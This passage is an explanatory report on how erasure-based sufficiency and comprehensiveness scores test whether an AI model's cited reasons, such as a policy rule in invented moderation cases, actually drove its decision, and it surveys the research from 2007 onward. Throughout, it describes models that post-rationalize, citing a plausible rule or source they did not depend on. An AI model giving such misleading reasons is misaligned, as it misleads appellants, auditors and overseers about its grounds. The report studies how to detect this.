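# Sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests of the moral and policy reasons that AI models cite

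## What it means to test a cited reason

Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are two scores for checking an explanation of an automated decision. They come from explainable natural-language processing, which tries to find out why a program classified a text as it did. Both scores use erasure, in which a tester deletes, masks or replaces part of the input and records how the output changes. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's support for its decision falls when the tester removes the stated reason. Sufficiency measures how far that support falls when the tester keeps only the stated reason.

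Researchers first built sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores for reasons that consisted of a few highlighted words, such as the phrase that led a program to classify a film review as negative. Language models that refuse a request, remove a post or decide a case now often cite a policy rule, a legal provision or a moral principle instead. This report calls these reasons cited principles, and they are much harder to erase than a phrase in a review.

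### An invented moderation case

In this invented example, a social network uses a language model to moderate posts. The model receives a prompt containing one post and a policy of five rules. The rules forbid (1) threats of violence, (2) slurs against ethnic or religious groups, (3) publishing a person's home address without consent, (4) undeclared advertising, and (5) impersonation. The post reads: "My landlord, Dana Whitlock, has put the rent up again. What a leech. She lives at 14 Elm Court." The model outputs REMOVE with probability 0.92 and cites Rule 3.

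A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and at each step it assigns every possible next piece a probability, with all the probabilities adding up to 1. At the point where the decision belongs, the model gives REMOVE 0.92 and KEEP almost all of the remaining 0.08. The 0.92 describes the model's output on this input, not the chance that removal is correct under the policy. The probability is useful to a tester because it can change gradually, while the verdict can only switch between REMOVE and KEEP. If the tester deletes a sentence and the probability of REMOVE falls to 0.55, the verdict stays the same, although the model favors it much less strongly. Both scores are differences between two such probabilities.

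A rationale is the text that someone offers as the reason for a decision. In *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators marked the evidence for each answer, a rationale is always a snippet of the input. In that sense, the rationale for removing the post would be "She lives at 14 Elm Court". The moderation model cites Rule 3 instead, so the word "rationale" must also cover a cited rule.

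### Faithful and plausible reasons

Rule 3 is a good reason to remove the post, and most readers would accept it, so the citation is plausible. Readers cannot see whether it is also faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. The paper's example is a system with a separate component that writes explanations and is trained on explanations that people wrote. This component learns to write what a person would have said, and nothing in its training ties its explanations to what the classifier did.

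Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to confuse plausibility with faithfulness. They give the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge will rely on grounds that played no part in the prediction. An obviously bad explanation would do less harm, because the judge would discount it.

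Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Better performance by users does not establish it either. They imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Its users would do better with the highlights, because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, yet every highlight misreports what the program relied on. The argument is sound for ratings, but choosing what to erase still requires human judgement, because somebody has to decide which words count as the address.

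Erasure avoids relying on raters by testing the model's behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg identify, without endorsing, its assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The Whitlock post shows how independence can fail. A street address alone identifies nobody in particular, and a name alone discloses little. Suppose deleting the address lowers the probability of REMOVE from 0.92 to 0.10, and deleting the name instead lowers it to 0.30. The drops of 0.82 and 0.62 add up to 1.44, more than the original 0.92, so they cannot be separate shares of the decision.

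Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation method to be unfaithful for some inputs, because an explanation only approximates the process it describes and so loses information. They therefore want evaluators to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input, rather than ask whether it is faithful outright. A graded score suits that aim better than a pass or a fail.

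### Four questions about one citation

People who ask whether a model's citation is any good may have one of four questions in mind:

- Is the citation real?
- Does it support the decision?
- Does it convince people?
- Did the decision depend on it?

A tester can check whether a cited rule exists by looking at the policy. If a model cites Rule 7 of a five-rule policy, it has made the rule up. To find out whether Rule 3 supports removal, the tester has to compare the rule with the post. The natural way to measure persuasiveness is to survey readers. Of these four properties, sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests address only dependence, which is whether the model's decision depends on the cited reason. Reading cannot show this, so the tester has to change something and run the model again.

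A model can cite a source that its answer did not depend on. This is easiest to see in systems that fetch documents, put them in the prompt and cite them in the answer. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. One of the fetched documents states that it is Berlin, and the system answers "Berlin" and cites that document. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have learned the answer in training and then looked for a document that agreed. The output, including the citation, is the same in both cases. Wallat and colleagues call the second behaviour post-rationalization.

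Their definition of a faithful citation requires that the cited document is among those the system fetched, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. Including support in the definition makes it harder to examine mistakes. Suppose 14 Elm Court is Whitlock's letting office and the moderation model mistook it for her home. Rule 3 does not cover offices, so the citation fails to support the removal. But the model did remove the post because of the address and the rule, and its citation reports this accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg insist, more usefully, that evaluators must be able to explain wrong predictions just as well as right ones. Someone appealing the removal needs to know that the model misapplied Rule 3, and calling the citation unfaithful would hide this. Faithfulness is better defined as dependence alone, with support assessed separately.

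### Where a principle can sit

To test whether a decision depended on a cited principle, the tester has to change that principle where it occurs. It may appear in the input as the facts it picks out, here the address in the post, or as policy text in the prompt, here the wording of Rule 3. It may also exist only in the model's weights, the numbers set by training.

The table gives the probability of REMOVE for three invented models, which all cite Rule 3 and start at 0.92. In the "Rule 3 reversed" column, the tester has rewritten the rule so that anyone may publish a home address, with or without consent.

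| Invented model | Nothing changed | Address deleted | Rule 3 deleted | Rule 3 reversed | "What a leech" deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the policy in the prompt | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.91 |
| Removes home addresses out of habit from training | 0.92 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Reacts to the insult | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.15 |

Deleting the address exposes the model that reacts to the insult. No rule in the policy forbids calling a landlord a leech, so its citation of Rule 3 hides a ground that the platform never adopted. The deletion doesn't separate the other two models, because both depend on the address. Only a change to the policy text separates them. This difference matters in practice because, if the platform amends Rule 3 to let people publish landlords' registered addresses, the habit-driven model will keep removing such posts and citing Rule 3.

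Deleting a rule and reversing it are also different tests. A model might apply Rule 3 when the rule is there and fall back on a similar norm from its training when it is gone. Deletion would then barely change the probability of the decision, even though the model had been relying on the text. Reversing the rule puts the text in conflict with the training, so a decision that follows the new text is clearer evidence that the model uses the text. If the decision doesn't follow the new text, the result is harder to interpret, because a model that faithfully applies ordinary rules may still not apply one that permits what its training discouraged.

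When the prompt contains no policy, only the post and the question of whether it should stay up, the model may answer REMOVE and give the reason that publishing someone's address violates her privacy. The tester can still delete the address, but that tests whether the model relies on a fact. The privacy principle has no words in the input to delete, so the tester has to vary the case and check whether the decision follows the pattern the principle predicts. The decision should change if the tester swaps the home address for the town hall's or adds that Whitlock agreed to the post, and it should stay the same if the tester makes the post polite or turns the landlord into a tenant. A decision that follows this pattern is evidence that the model relies on the principle, though weaker evidence than the table offers for a written rule. Concern about physical danger to Whitlock would lead to the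 same decision in most of these cases. To tell the two reasons apart, a researcher needs cases where they lead to different decisions, or has to intervene on the model's internal workings.

### Reasons for refusing credit

An unfaithful citation leads users to appeal on the wrong grounds. If the insult-driven model removed the post but cited Rule 3, the user may prove that Whitlock consented, post again with the consent attached, and have the post removed again. Unfaithful citations also mislead an auditor who counts citations to learn which rules the platform enforces most heavily.

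In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must tell the applicant the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) traces this duty to 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A federal rule called Regulation B puts the duty into practice. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official interpretation of that rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, the stated reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. A lender that used the age of the applicant's car has to name it, even if the applicant cannot see what a car's age has to do with repaying a loan. The law therefore requires the reasons to be faithful even when they seem implausible.

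The sample forms that come with the regulation list common reasons for lenders to tick. According to CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces federal regulations, ticking the closest item does not satisfy the duty if the lender used a different factor. A lender that looks only at bank references must write "insufficient bank references", not "insufficient credit references". A post-rationalizing model would do roughly what the rule forbids, giving the closest available reason instead of the one it used.

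Shanklin and colleagues argue that the general idea of faithfulness leaves open exactly what an explanation claims. They also trace lenders' duty to explain refusals to two purposes. Lawmakers expected that lenders who had to explain themselves would discriminate less, and they wanted applicants to learn where they fell short and to correct errors in their records. Unfaithful reasons defeat both purposes. A lender could refuse someone because of a protected characteristic and cite "length of residence" instead. An applicant whose file wrongly shows a missed payment would have no reason to check it if the notice mentioned only length of residence.

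The duty to give reasons has outlasted some of the official guidance on it. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB held that the duty applies in full to credit decisions that rest on complex algorithms, as Shanklin and colleagues summarize it. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists that circular and a 2023 companion as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. A rule that took effect on July 21, 2026 eliminated the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful because of its results alone, as the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. The rule left the duty to give reasons in place, according to Shanklin and colleagues. In August 2026 the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, was still telling members of Congress that the duty covers decisions made with AI (NCLC, 2026).

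Unlike the moderation case, a credit notice has to name factors in the applicant's record, which are facts of the input, but the lender need not cite a rule or explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. The regulation also doesn't prescribe a test of accuracy. The CFPB's interpretation accepts various methods for picking the principal reasons and describes two, which are to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of those who just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. With a scorecard that adds up points for each factor, this comparison gives much the same result as erasure, because the points missing on a factor are exactly what the applicant would gain by reaching the average. This may not hold for a model that combines its inputs in more complicated ways, where the only way to learn what a factor contributed is to change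 it and run the model again.

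## How the two scores were defined, 2007 to 2020

The comprehensiveness score goes back to a method for training classifiers on less data. A person who labels a film review as negative usually knows which phrases led to that judgment, but the label doesn't record them. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, therefore asked annotators to highlight the phrases that would persuade someone to see the film or avoid it, and called these phrases rationales. One of the three researchers annotated 1,800 reviews, marking an average of between eight and nine phrases in each.

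From each phrase they made a contrast example, which is a copy of the review without that phrase. A classifier that has learned the right lesson should be less sure of its verdict on the copy than on the original. Their classifier was a support vector machine, which gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a document. For a positive review, they added this requirement to its training:

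w · x − w · v ≥ µ

Here x is the original review, v is the copy, w is the list of weights, and µ is the margin by which the original's score must exceed the copy's. Training allowed violations of this requirement but penalized them. With 1,600 training reviews, the contrast examples raised accuracy on unseen reviews from 88.5 to 92.2 percent.

Zaidan and colleagues also ran both halves of the later test on the training data. When they deleted the highlighted phrases from the training reviews, the resulting classifier did much worse on intact reviews. When they deleted everything except the phrases, it did worse still. So the phrases held much of the usable evidence, but a classifier could not learn the task from them alone. Both results concern what the phrases can teach a new classifier, not what a trained classifier relies on. They also warned that deletion leaves ungrammatical sentences,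 which later researchers found to be a serious problem, and suggested replacing each deleted word with a placeholder.

### Models that select their own evidence

Highlighting takes people time. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, did without it by building sufficiency into the model. They trained two neural networks together. The first, the generator, reads the whole text and selects some of its words. The second, the encoder, receives only the selected words and predicts the answer from them. Training minimizes this cost:

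cost = (prediction error)² + λ₁ · (number of words selected) + λ₂ · (number of switches between selected and unselected words)

The first term makes the selection sufficient, because the encoder receives only the selected words. The other two terms favor selecting a few adjacent words, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights.

Lei and colleagues tested the design on beer reviews whose writers had rated appearance, smell and palate separately. For a five-star appearance rating, a good selection would be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Annotators had already marked which sentences in about 1,000 reviews dealt with which aspect, so the researchers could count how many selected words fell in the right sentences. For appearance, 96 percent did, compared with 81 percent for a network that ranked words by attention (the weights it gives to words when combining them) and 38 percent for a support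 vector machine.

Those percentages measure plausibility, meaning agreement with people. The argument for faithfulness is that, by design, the encoder cannot depend on words it never receives. Researchers have continued to build select-then-predict models, and *Hopfield-Fenchel-Young Networks* (2024) describes one for sentiment prediction.

Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, identified a flaw in the argument. The generator reads the whole text, so it may predict the answer itself and encode it in the words it selects for the second network. In their toy case, the generator selects the first word of the text when the answer is negative and the last word when it is positive. The second network can then predict the answer perfectly from the word's position, even though the one-word rationale explains nothing. Yu and colleagues call this degeneration,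 and they saw signs of it in trained models. For a review complaining that a beer "looks pretty gross", a model without their remedy selected a full stop, the word "looks" and two instances of "no".

Their remedy was to examine the words that the generator leaves behind. They wrote down what a good rationale must satisfy, using X for the text, R for the rationale, Rᶜ for the leftover words and Y for the correct label:

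- Sufficiency: p(Y | R) = p(Y | X). The rationale predicts the label exactly as well as the full text does.
- Comprehensiveness: H(Y | Rᶜ) ≥ H(Y | R) + h. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so the leftover words must leave the label more uncertain than the rationale does, by at least h.
- Compactness: the rationale contains few words, in few separate pieces.

The one-word code is sufficient and compact but not comprehensive, because every informative word is left unselected. To enforce comprehensiveness, Yu and colleagues added a third network, the complement predictor, which is trained to predict the label from the unselected words while the generator is trained to make it fail.

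Their results on short passages about a beer's appearance show how much a sufficient rationale can leave out. In one version, the generator received a predicted label before it chose its words, which makes it easier to pass the label to the predictor in code. Without the third network, the complement predictor, this version predicted sentiment from the rationale with 87.0 percent accuracy, almost the same as the 87.1 percent that a classifier reached on the full text. A predictor that saw only the remaining words reached 85.8 percent, so those words still held nearly all the evidence. Training against the complement predictor reduced that figure to 73.6 percent and the main predictor's accuracy by less than two points, but 73.6 percent is still far above the roughly 50 percent expected from guessing. The researchers had limited rationales to about eight words, and reviewers who dislike a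 beer's appearance tend to say so more than once.

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2018), in *Extractive Adversarial Networks*, had already arrived at the same device independently while building explanations for classifiers that detect personal attacks in online comments. They were concerned about repetition. If a comment contains two insults and either would justify the verdict, an explanation that shows only one is sufficient, but a moderator who reads it misses the other.

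### The ERASER formulas

DeYoung and colleagues took the names sufficiency and comprehensiveness from Yu and colleagues, and the contrast examples from Zaidan and colleagues, and made two scores that a tester can compute for a finished classifier:

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

In both formulas, x is the full input, r is the rationale, and x∖r is the input without the rationale. The class the model predicts on the full input is j, and m(·)ⱼ is the probability the model gives to that class. The class stays fixed, so if erasing the rationale makes the model switch from REMOVE to KEEP, the tester still records the probability of REMOVE.

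A faithful rationale should have a high comprehensiveness score and a low sufficiency score. The name "sufficiency" is awkward, because a high score means the rationale is insufficient. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident after the tester removed the rationale, and a negative sufficiency score means the model is more confident with the rationale alone than with the whole text.

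The terms "sufficiency" and "comprehensiveness" stayed the same, but their meanings changed. Yu and colleagues trained a new network on the leftover words. That network may find evidence the original model ignored, so their condition tests what evidence the text contains. DeYoung and colleagues ran the same model again on the shortened input, so their scores measure how that model uses the text. Testing whether a moderation model depended on Rule 3 therefore requires the kind of measurement DeYoung and colleagues used.

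### Rationales of several lengths

Many explanation methods don't select words at all. An attribution method gives every word a number for its importance, and the tester has to decide how many of the top words count as the rationale. DeYoung and colleagues offer two solutions. One is to take as many words as human annotators highlighted on average in that dataset. The other is to try several lengths and average the results, which gives the area over the perturbation curve, or AOPC:

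AOPC comprehensiveness = 1/(|B| + 1) × Σₖ [m(x)ⱼ − m(x∖rₖ)ⱼ], with k running from 0 to |B|

B is a set of five bins holding the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of words by importance, and rₖ contains all the words up to and including bin k. At k = 0 the tester has erased nothing, so the difference is zero. Suppose the five erasures lower the probability by 0.02, 0.10, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.70. These drops add up to 1.72, and dividing by six, to count k = 0, gives a score of 0.29. The AOPC version of sufficiency uses the same calculation but keeps rₖ instead of erasing it.

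Percentages suit long documents better than short ones. The Whitlock post has 19 words, so 1 percent of it is about a fifth of a word and 5 percent is just under one word. Unless the tester rounds up, the first two bins are empty.

At any single length, the score also does not reflect how much importance the attribution method assigns to each selected word. In *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, Zhao and Aletras (2023) give the example of two methods that choose the same top two words but rank them in opposite orders, and so get the same score when both words are erased. They propose a softer erasure that acts on each word's vector, the list of numbers that represents the word in the model. To measure comprehensiveness, they blank out a random part of every vector, with a larger part for more important words. To measure sufficiency, they blank out a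 smaller part for more important words.

### What the benchmark measured

The seven ERASER datasets differ in length and task. The shortest texts, in e-SNLI, are pairs of sentences, and the model decides whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The longest, in Evidence Inference, are full reports of clinical trials, averaging nearly 4,800 words and punctuation marks. Movie Reviews continues the annotation work that Zaidan and colleagues began. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, FEVER has factual claims to check against sources, MultiRC has questions whose answers draw on several sentences, and CoS-E has multiple-choice common-sense questions. None requires a model to apply a moral principle or a written policy.

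People who highlight evidence in such datasets often mark enough to support the answer, but not all of it. DeYoung and colleagues therefore paid people to mark every piece of evidence in parts of three test sets. For the clinical trial reports, they hired medical professionals, who needed about half an hour for each one.

"ERASER: A Benchmark to Evaluate Rationalized NLP Models" treated select-then-predict models as faithful by construction and scored them only on agreement with human highlights. That was generous, because Yu and colleagues had already reported that these models can degenerate, with the generator selecting a single word as a code for the label. The second network does depend on that word, but nobody can see why the generator selected it.

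DeYoung and colleagues computed the faithfulness scores for ordinary classifiers. To explain the classifiers' predictions, they ranked words by attention, by gradient (how much the output changes when a word's representation changes slightly), and by LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model to the results. They used random rankings as a reference. The table gives the AOPC scores for three of the datasets.

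| Ranking | Movie Reviews: comp. | Movie Reviews: suff. | FEVER: comp. | FEVER: suff. | e-SNLI: comp. | e-SNLI: suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.129 | 0.097 | 0.037 | 0.122 | 0.105 | 0.583 |
| Gradient | 0.142 | 0.112 | 0.059 | 0.136 | 0.180 | 0.472 |
| LIME | 0.187 | 0.093 | 0.212 | 0.014 | 0.437 | 0.389 |
| Random | 0.058 | 0.330 | 0.034 | 0.122 | 0.081 | 0.487 |

LIME had the best score on both measures in six of the seven datasets, and gradients did best on the clinical trials. LIME may have led partly because it estimates importance by altering the input and recording the output, which is close to how the scores are calculated.

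Attention scored poorly. On FEVER its comprehensiveness was hardly better than a random ranking's, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than random. Yet attention agreed best with the human highlights in five of the seven datasets, including Movie Reviews. The words that best matched the human highlights were often not the words whose removal most changed the model's output.

The scores also depend on the classifier being tested. On BoolQ, where the classifier was weak, no ranking scored above 0.03 on comprehensiveness. LIME's sufficiency there was −0.154, so the classifier was more confident in its answer seeing only the top words than seeing the whole passage. DeYoung and colleagues did not claim their metrics were the best, and they preferred to call their public ranking a "results board" rather than a leaderboard. Later researchers found that different faithfulness metrics can rank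 the same methods in different orders.

### Scoring Rule 3 and the address

A fourth invented moderation model, like the earlier three, gives REMOVE a probability of 0.92 on the Whitlock post and cites Rule 3. The tester scores two candidate rationales, the text of Rule 3 in the policy and the address in the post. When working on a rationale in one document, the tester leaves the other document unchanged.

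| Rationale | Probability of REMOVE with the rationale erased | Probability of REMOVE with only the rationale kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 3 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.92 − 0.88 = 0.04 | 0.92 − 0.90 = 0.02 |
| The address | 0.21 | 0.60 | 0.92 − 0.21 = 0.71 | 0.92 − 0.60 = 0.32 |

The model depends heavily on the address and hardly at all on the wording of the rule, probably because of the same training habit that drove one of the three earlier models. That habit works without the rule, but without the address the post contains little that would trigger either the habit or Rule 3.

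Rule 3 has an excellent sufficiency score, but the score means very little here because the model was already inclined to remove the post. The test deleted the other four rules and left the post intact, including the address. If the tester had kept only Rule 4, on undeclared advertising, the probability might also have stayed near 0.90. A sufficiency score for a rule is informative only if the model gives a clearly different result for the post without a policy.

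The address has a weaker sufficiency score because the tester erased the rest of the post, including Whitlock's name. Without that context, the model's score for removal drops by 0.32 to 0.60, so it still leans towards removal.

### Rescaling by the empty input

How large a drop of 0.71 is depends on how far the probability could have fallen. Some models favour one answer even when they receive no text. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, met this problem when they scored human highlights on six datasets, including one of Wikipedia comments with and without personal attacks. Annotators had highlighted the attacks, so harmless comments had few highlights or none. An empty rationale should explain nothing, but these rationales scored as highly sufficient because the classifier answered "no attack" whether it received the full comment or no text.

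Their solution is to measure how far the probability falls when the model receives nothing at all, and to express the other drops as shares of that fall:

null difference = max(0, probability on the full input − probability on the empty input)

normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness ÷ null difference

normalized sufficiency = 1 − (sufficiency ÷ null difference)

Carton and colleagues write the last formula in a longer but equivalent form. They replace negative drops with zero and keep the results between 0 and 1. They also reverse sufficiency, so a high value is good on both normalized scores.

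If the moderation model gives REMOVE a probability of 0.10 when the post is blank, the null difference is 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82. The address then has a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.71 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.87, which means that erasing it causes about 87 percent of the drop in probability caused by erasing the whole post. Its normalized sufficiency is 1 − 0.32 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.61.

On real data, the harmless comments no longer had high sufficiency after normalization. On FEVER, the highlights had seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones. This gap mostly disappeared, which means it came largely from the classifier's bias toward one label. Similar gaps on Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained.

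For a cited rule, the empty baseline should be the post with no policy, rather than a blank post, because the test of Rule 3 left the post unchanged. If that baseline gives 0.87, the null difference is only 0.05. Rule 3 then has a normalized comprehensiveness of 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.80 and a normalized sufficiency of 1 − 0.02 ÷ 0.05 = 0.60, nearly the same as the address. These figures are correct, but they measure Rule 3's share of the policy's tiny influence, so reporting them without the raw drop of 0.04 would badly mislead the reader.

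### Four combinations of scores

Low comprehensiveness does not prove that a model ignored its stated reason. For example, a post that reads "Dana Whitlock lives at 14 Elm Court. I'm going round tonight with a bat" breaks two rules, because it publishes a home address and threatens violence. Four toy models each assign REMOVE a probability of 0.92 and cite the address. Each model's probability drops to 0.10 when its own condition for removal fails.

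| Toy model removes the post if it contains | Address erased | Only the address kept | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An address | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.82 (high) | 0 (low) |
| An address or a threat | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 (low) | 0 (low) |
| An address and a threat | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 (high) | 0.82 (high) |
| A threat | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0 (low) | 0.82 (high) |

The first model fits the textbook description of a faithful citation. The address is both necessary for the decision and enough to produce it.

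The address has a comprehensiveness of zero in the "either" model, as it does in the model that checks only for threats. But the "either" model would remove the post for the address if the threat were absent, and erasing the address changes nothing only because the threat is still there. Carton and colleagues found a real case among the personal attacks, where their annotator had marked one insult in a comment and missed another. The marked insult was perfectly sufficient, but erasing it lowered the probability by only 0.001 because the second insult supported the same verdict.

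Both scores can also be low because the model would give the same answer to an empty input, like the classifier that found no attack in an empty comment. The null difference is close to zero for such a model and 0.82 for the "either" model, so it distinguishes the two cases.

The "both" model treats an address as dangerous only when a threat comes with it. It cites the address accurately but incompletely, as the high sufficiency score shows. Carton and colleagues report a similar example from e-SNLI, in which a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying" on it in the other. Annotators marked those two words as the contradiction. Erasing them lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.999, but keeping only those two words lowered it by 0.998. Carton and colleagues count this as a failure of the metric, since the two words are enough for a person. The result seems right as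 a test of faithfulness, because the words were not enough for the model. The model may also have reacted badly to an input of two isolated words, which is a general weakness of erasure.

Low comprehensiveness with high sufficiency can mislead, although it looks like the clearest sign that a model did not use a reason. For example, the post might contain an ethnic slur as well as the address and the threat, and a model might remove posts with at least two of these three offences. If the tester erases the address, the model still removes the post because of the threat and the slur. If the tester keeps only the address, the model leaves the post up. Comprehensiveness is 0 and sufficiency is 0.82, the same as for the model that does not use addresses.

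The tester can separate a redundant reason from an unused one by erasing the competing reason first. In the "either" model, the probability stays at 0.92 after the tester erases the threat and falls to 0.10 after the tester also erases the address. In the model that looks only for threats, erasing the threat lowers the probability to 0.10, and also erasing the address does not change it. The procedure also works for the two-out-of-three model. It becomes laborious with many reasons, because each added reason doubles the number of combinations.

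Carton and colleagues removed a rationale's words at random, a twentieth at a time, and tracked its sufficiency and comprehensiveness. If the words duplicate each other, the rationale stays sufficient for a long time, but comprehensiveness falls quickly, because returning any one word to the text outside the rationale restores the decision. If the words depend on each other, sufficiency falls early and comprehensiveness stays high. Human highlights showed duplication in the three tasks that classify a single text, including the one on personal attacks, and mostly dependence in the three that compare a text with a question or a claim. Carton and colleagues warn that six datasets are too few to firmly attribute the difference to the type of task. If the pattern holds, low comprehensiveness in moderation, which also classifies single posts, would often come from repetition.

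Rule 3 is harder to test than the threat because the tester cannot first erase the competing reason, which is a habit from training and isn't in the prompt. To interpret the rule's comprehensiveness of 0.04, the tester has to reverse the rule, as in the earlier table.

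## When erasing text makes the input abnormal, 2018 to 2025

Erasing text can lower a model's confidence because it removes the reason the model was using, or because the remaining text is abnormal. Deleting the address from the Whitlock post leaves a sentence that stops after "She lives at". A moderation model trained on finished posts may give unreliable probabilities for broken ones. Researchers call such a text an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the model's training. If the model becomes less confident in every verdict when a sentence breaks off, the address will have a high comprehensiveness score even if the model ignores addresses. Sufficiency tests are more prone to this problem because they erase most of the text, sometimes keeping as little as 1 percent.

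### Retraining after removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be for image classifiers. Their network classified 76.68 percent of intact test photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent when they replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with an average value. A new network that they trained from scratch on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The remaining pixels still held most of the evidence, so the first network failed mainly because it had never seen such pictures.

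Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), builds on this comparison. An attribution method first ranks the pixels of every image by importance. The tester replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent in both the training and the test images, trains a new network from random starting weights, and records its accuracy. A good ranking makes accuracy fall quickly. Several popular attribution methods did no better than a random ranking. The procedure takes a lot of computation, because comparing 18 methods on three image collections required 540 altered datasets and five networks for each condition.

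In a small artificial dataset, only four of 16 features were informative, and the researchers tested a ranking that put the 12 useless ones first. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good. Retraining corrected this error, and accuracy held until they began removing informative features.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the importance estimates come from a different network than the one they test, but argue that the method is still meaningful. If accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. If it does not, either the pixels did not matter or other pixels carried the same information.

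That last possibility makes ROAR a poor check on a stated reason. In the example of the invented moderation model, posts containing home addresses might nearly always contain insults too. If the tester deletes every insult from the training posts and retrains, the new model learns to use the addresses and is as accurate as the old one. The insults then look unimportant, although the original model relied on nothing else. Retraining measures what evidence the data still contain, as Yu and colleagues' condition for comprehensiveness did in 2019, but a user appealing a removal needs to know what the model that removed the post relied on.

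Retraining can also leak the class label, a problem that Rong and colleagues identified in 2022 and that *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) describes. The positions of the removed pixels depend on the attribution method's output, which can differ from class to class. A new network can therefore learn to recognize the class from those positions, just as the second network in Yu and colleagues' toy case could infer the label from the position of a single word. Its accuracy then stays high even though the important pixels are gone, which makes a good ranking look bad.

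Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found an error in the opposite direction. They blurred attribution maps with a filter that had no access to the image or the network, so the blurring could not add information about what the network relied on. It still improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Removing pixels according to a blurred map takes out solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, a retrained network reached 71 percent accuracy after the researchers removed half the pixels at random, but only 28 percent after they removed one random rectangle of the same area. Text may behave similarly, since deleting a whole sentence removes its meaning more thoroughly than deleting as many scattered words, but Song and colleagues tested only images.

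### How accidents of training enter the scores

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, agree that abnormal inputs are a problem but reject the usual reason. Hooker and colleagues worried that a tester cannot tell whether accuracy fell because information was lost or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues reply that the cause is clear for a single trained model, because the tester replaced some words and the prediction changed. They accept that a model trained on such inputs might have answered differently, but it would have been a different model.

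Their own argument is that people who hear that a word was important to a decision assume the model learned to treat the word as evidence, so an importance score should depend only on what the model learned from its data. Jacovi and Goldberg had introduced the term "socially misaligned" for explanations that convey a different kind of information than people expect.

A neural network's output depends on its prior and its random seed as well as its training data. The prior is the set of tendencies that the network's design and training settings give it regardless of the data. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Both have some influence on ordinary inputs, but the data constrain the output. When an input is unlike anything in training, the data constrain the output little, so the prior and the seed can determine it and affect any score that the tester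 computes from it.

Hase and colleagues illustrate this with BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. Suppose someone trains it on a sentiment dictionary, where each input is a single word labeled positive or negative. A tester then erases the word by replacing it with BERT's mask placeholder. Every erased input is now the same placeholder, which never appeared in the dictionary. To add invented numbers, two copies of the model trained with different random seeds might both rate "good" as positive with probability 0.95, while one rates the placeholder 0.90 and the other 0.20. The comprehensiveness score of "good" is then 0.05 in one copy and 0.75 in the other, although both learned the same thing about the word.

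The argument is a good reason to distrust scores from abnormal inputs, but how distorted they are depends on how the tester erases the text.

### Five ways to remove a word

Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of BERT and its relative RoBERTa, with different seeds, on two datasets. SNLI contains the kind of sentence pairs found in e-SNLI, and SST-2 contains sentences from film reviews. They removed 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words at random and recorded how far accuracy fell. They compared five ways of removing them:

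- Slicing out deletes the words and closes the gap, as the original ERASER scores do.
- Masking puts the placeholder where each word was.
- Blocking attention leaves the words in place but prevents the model from using them.
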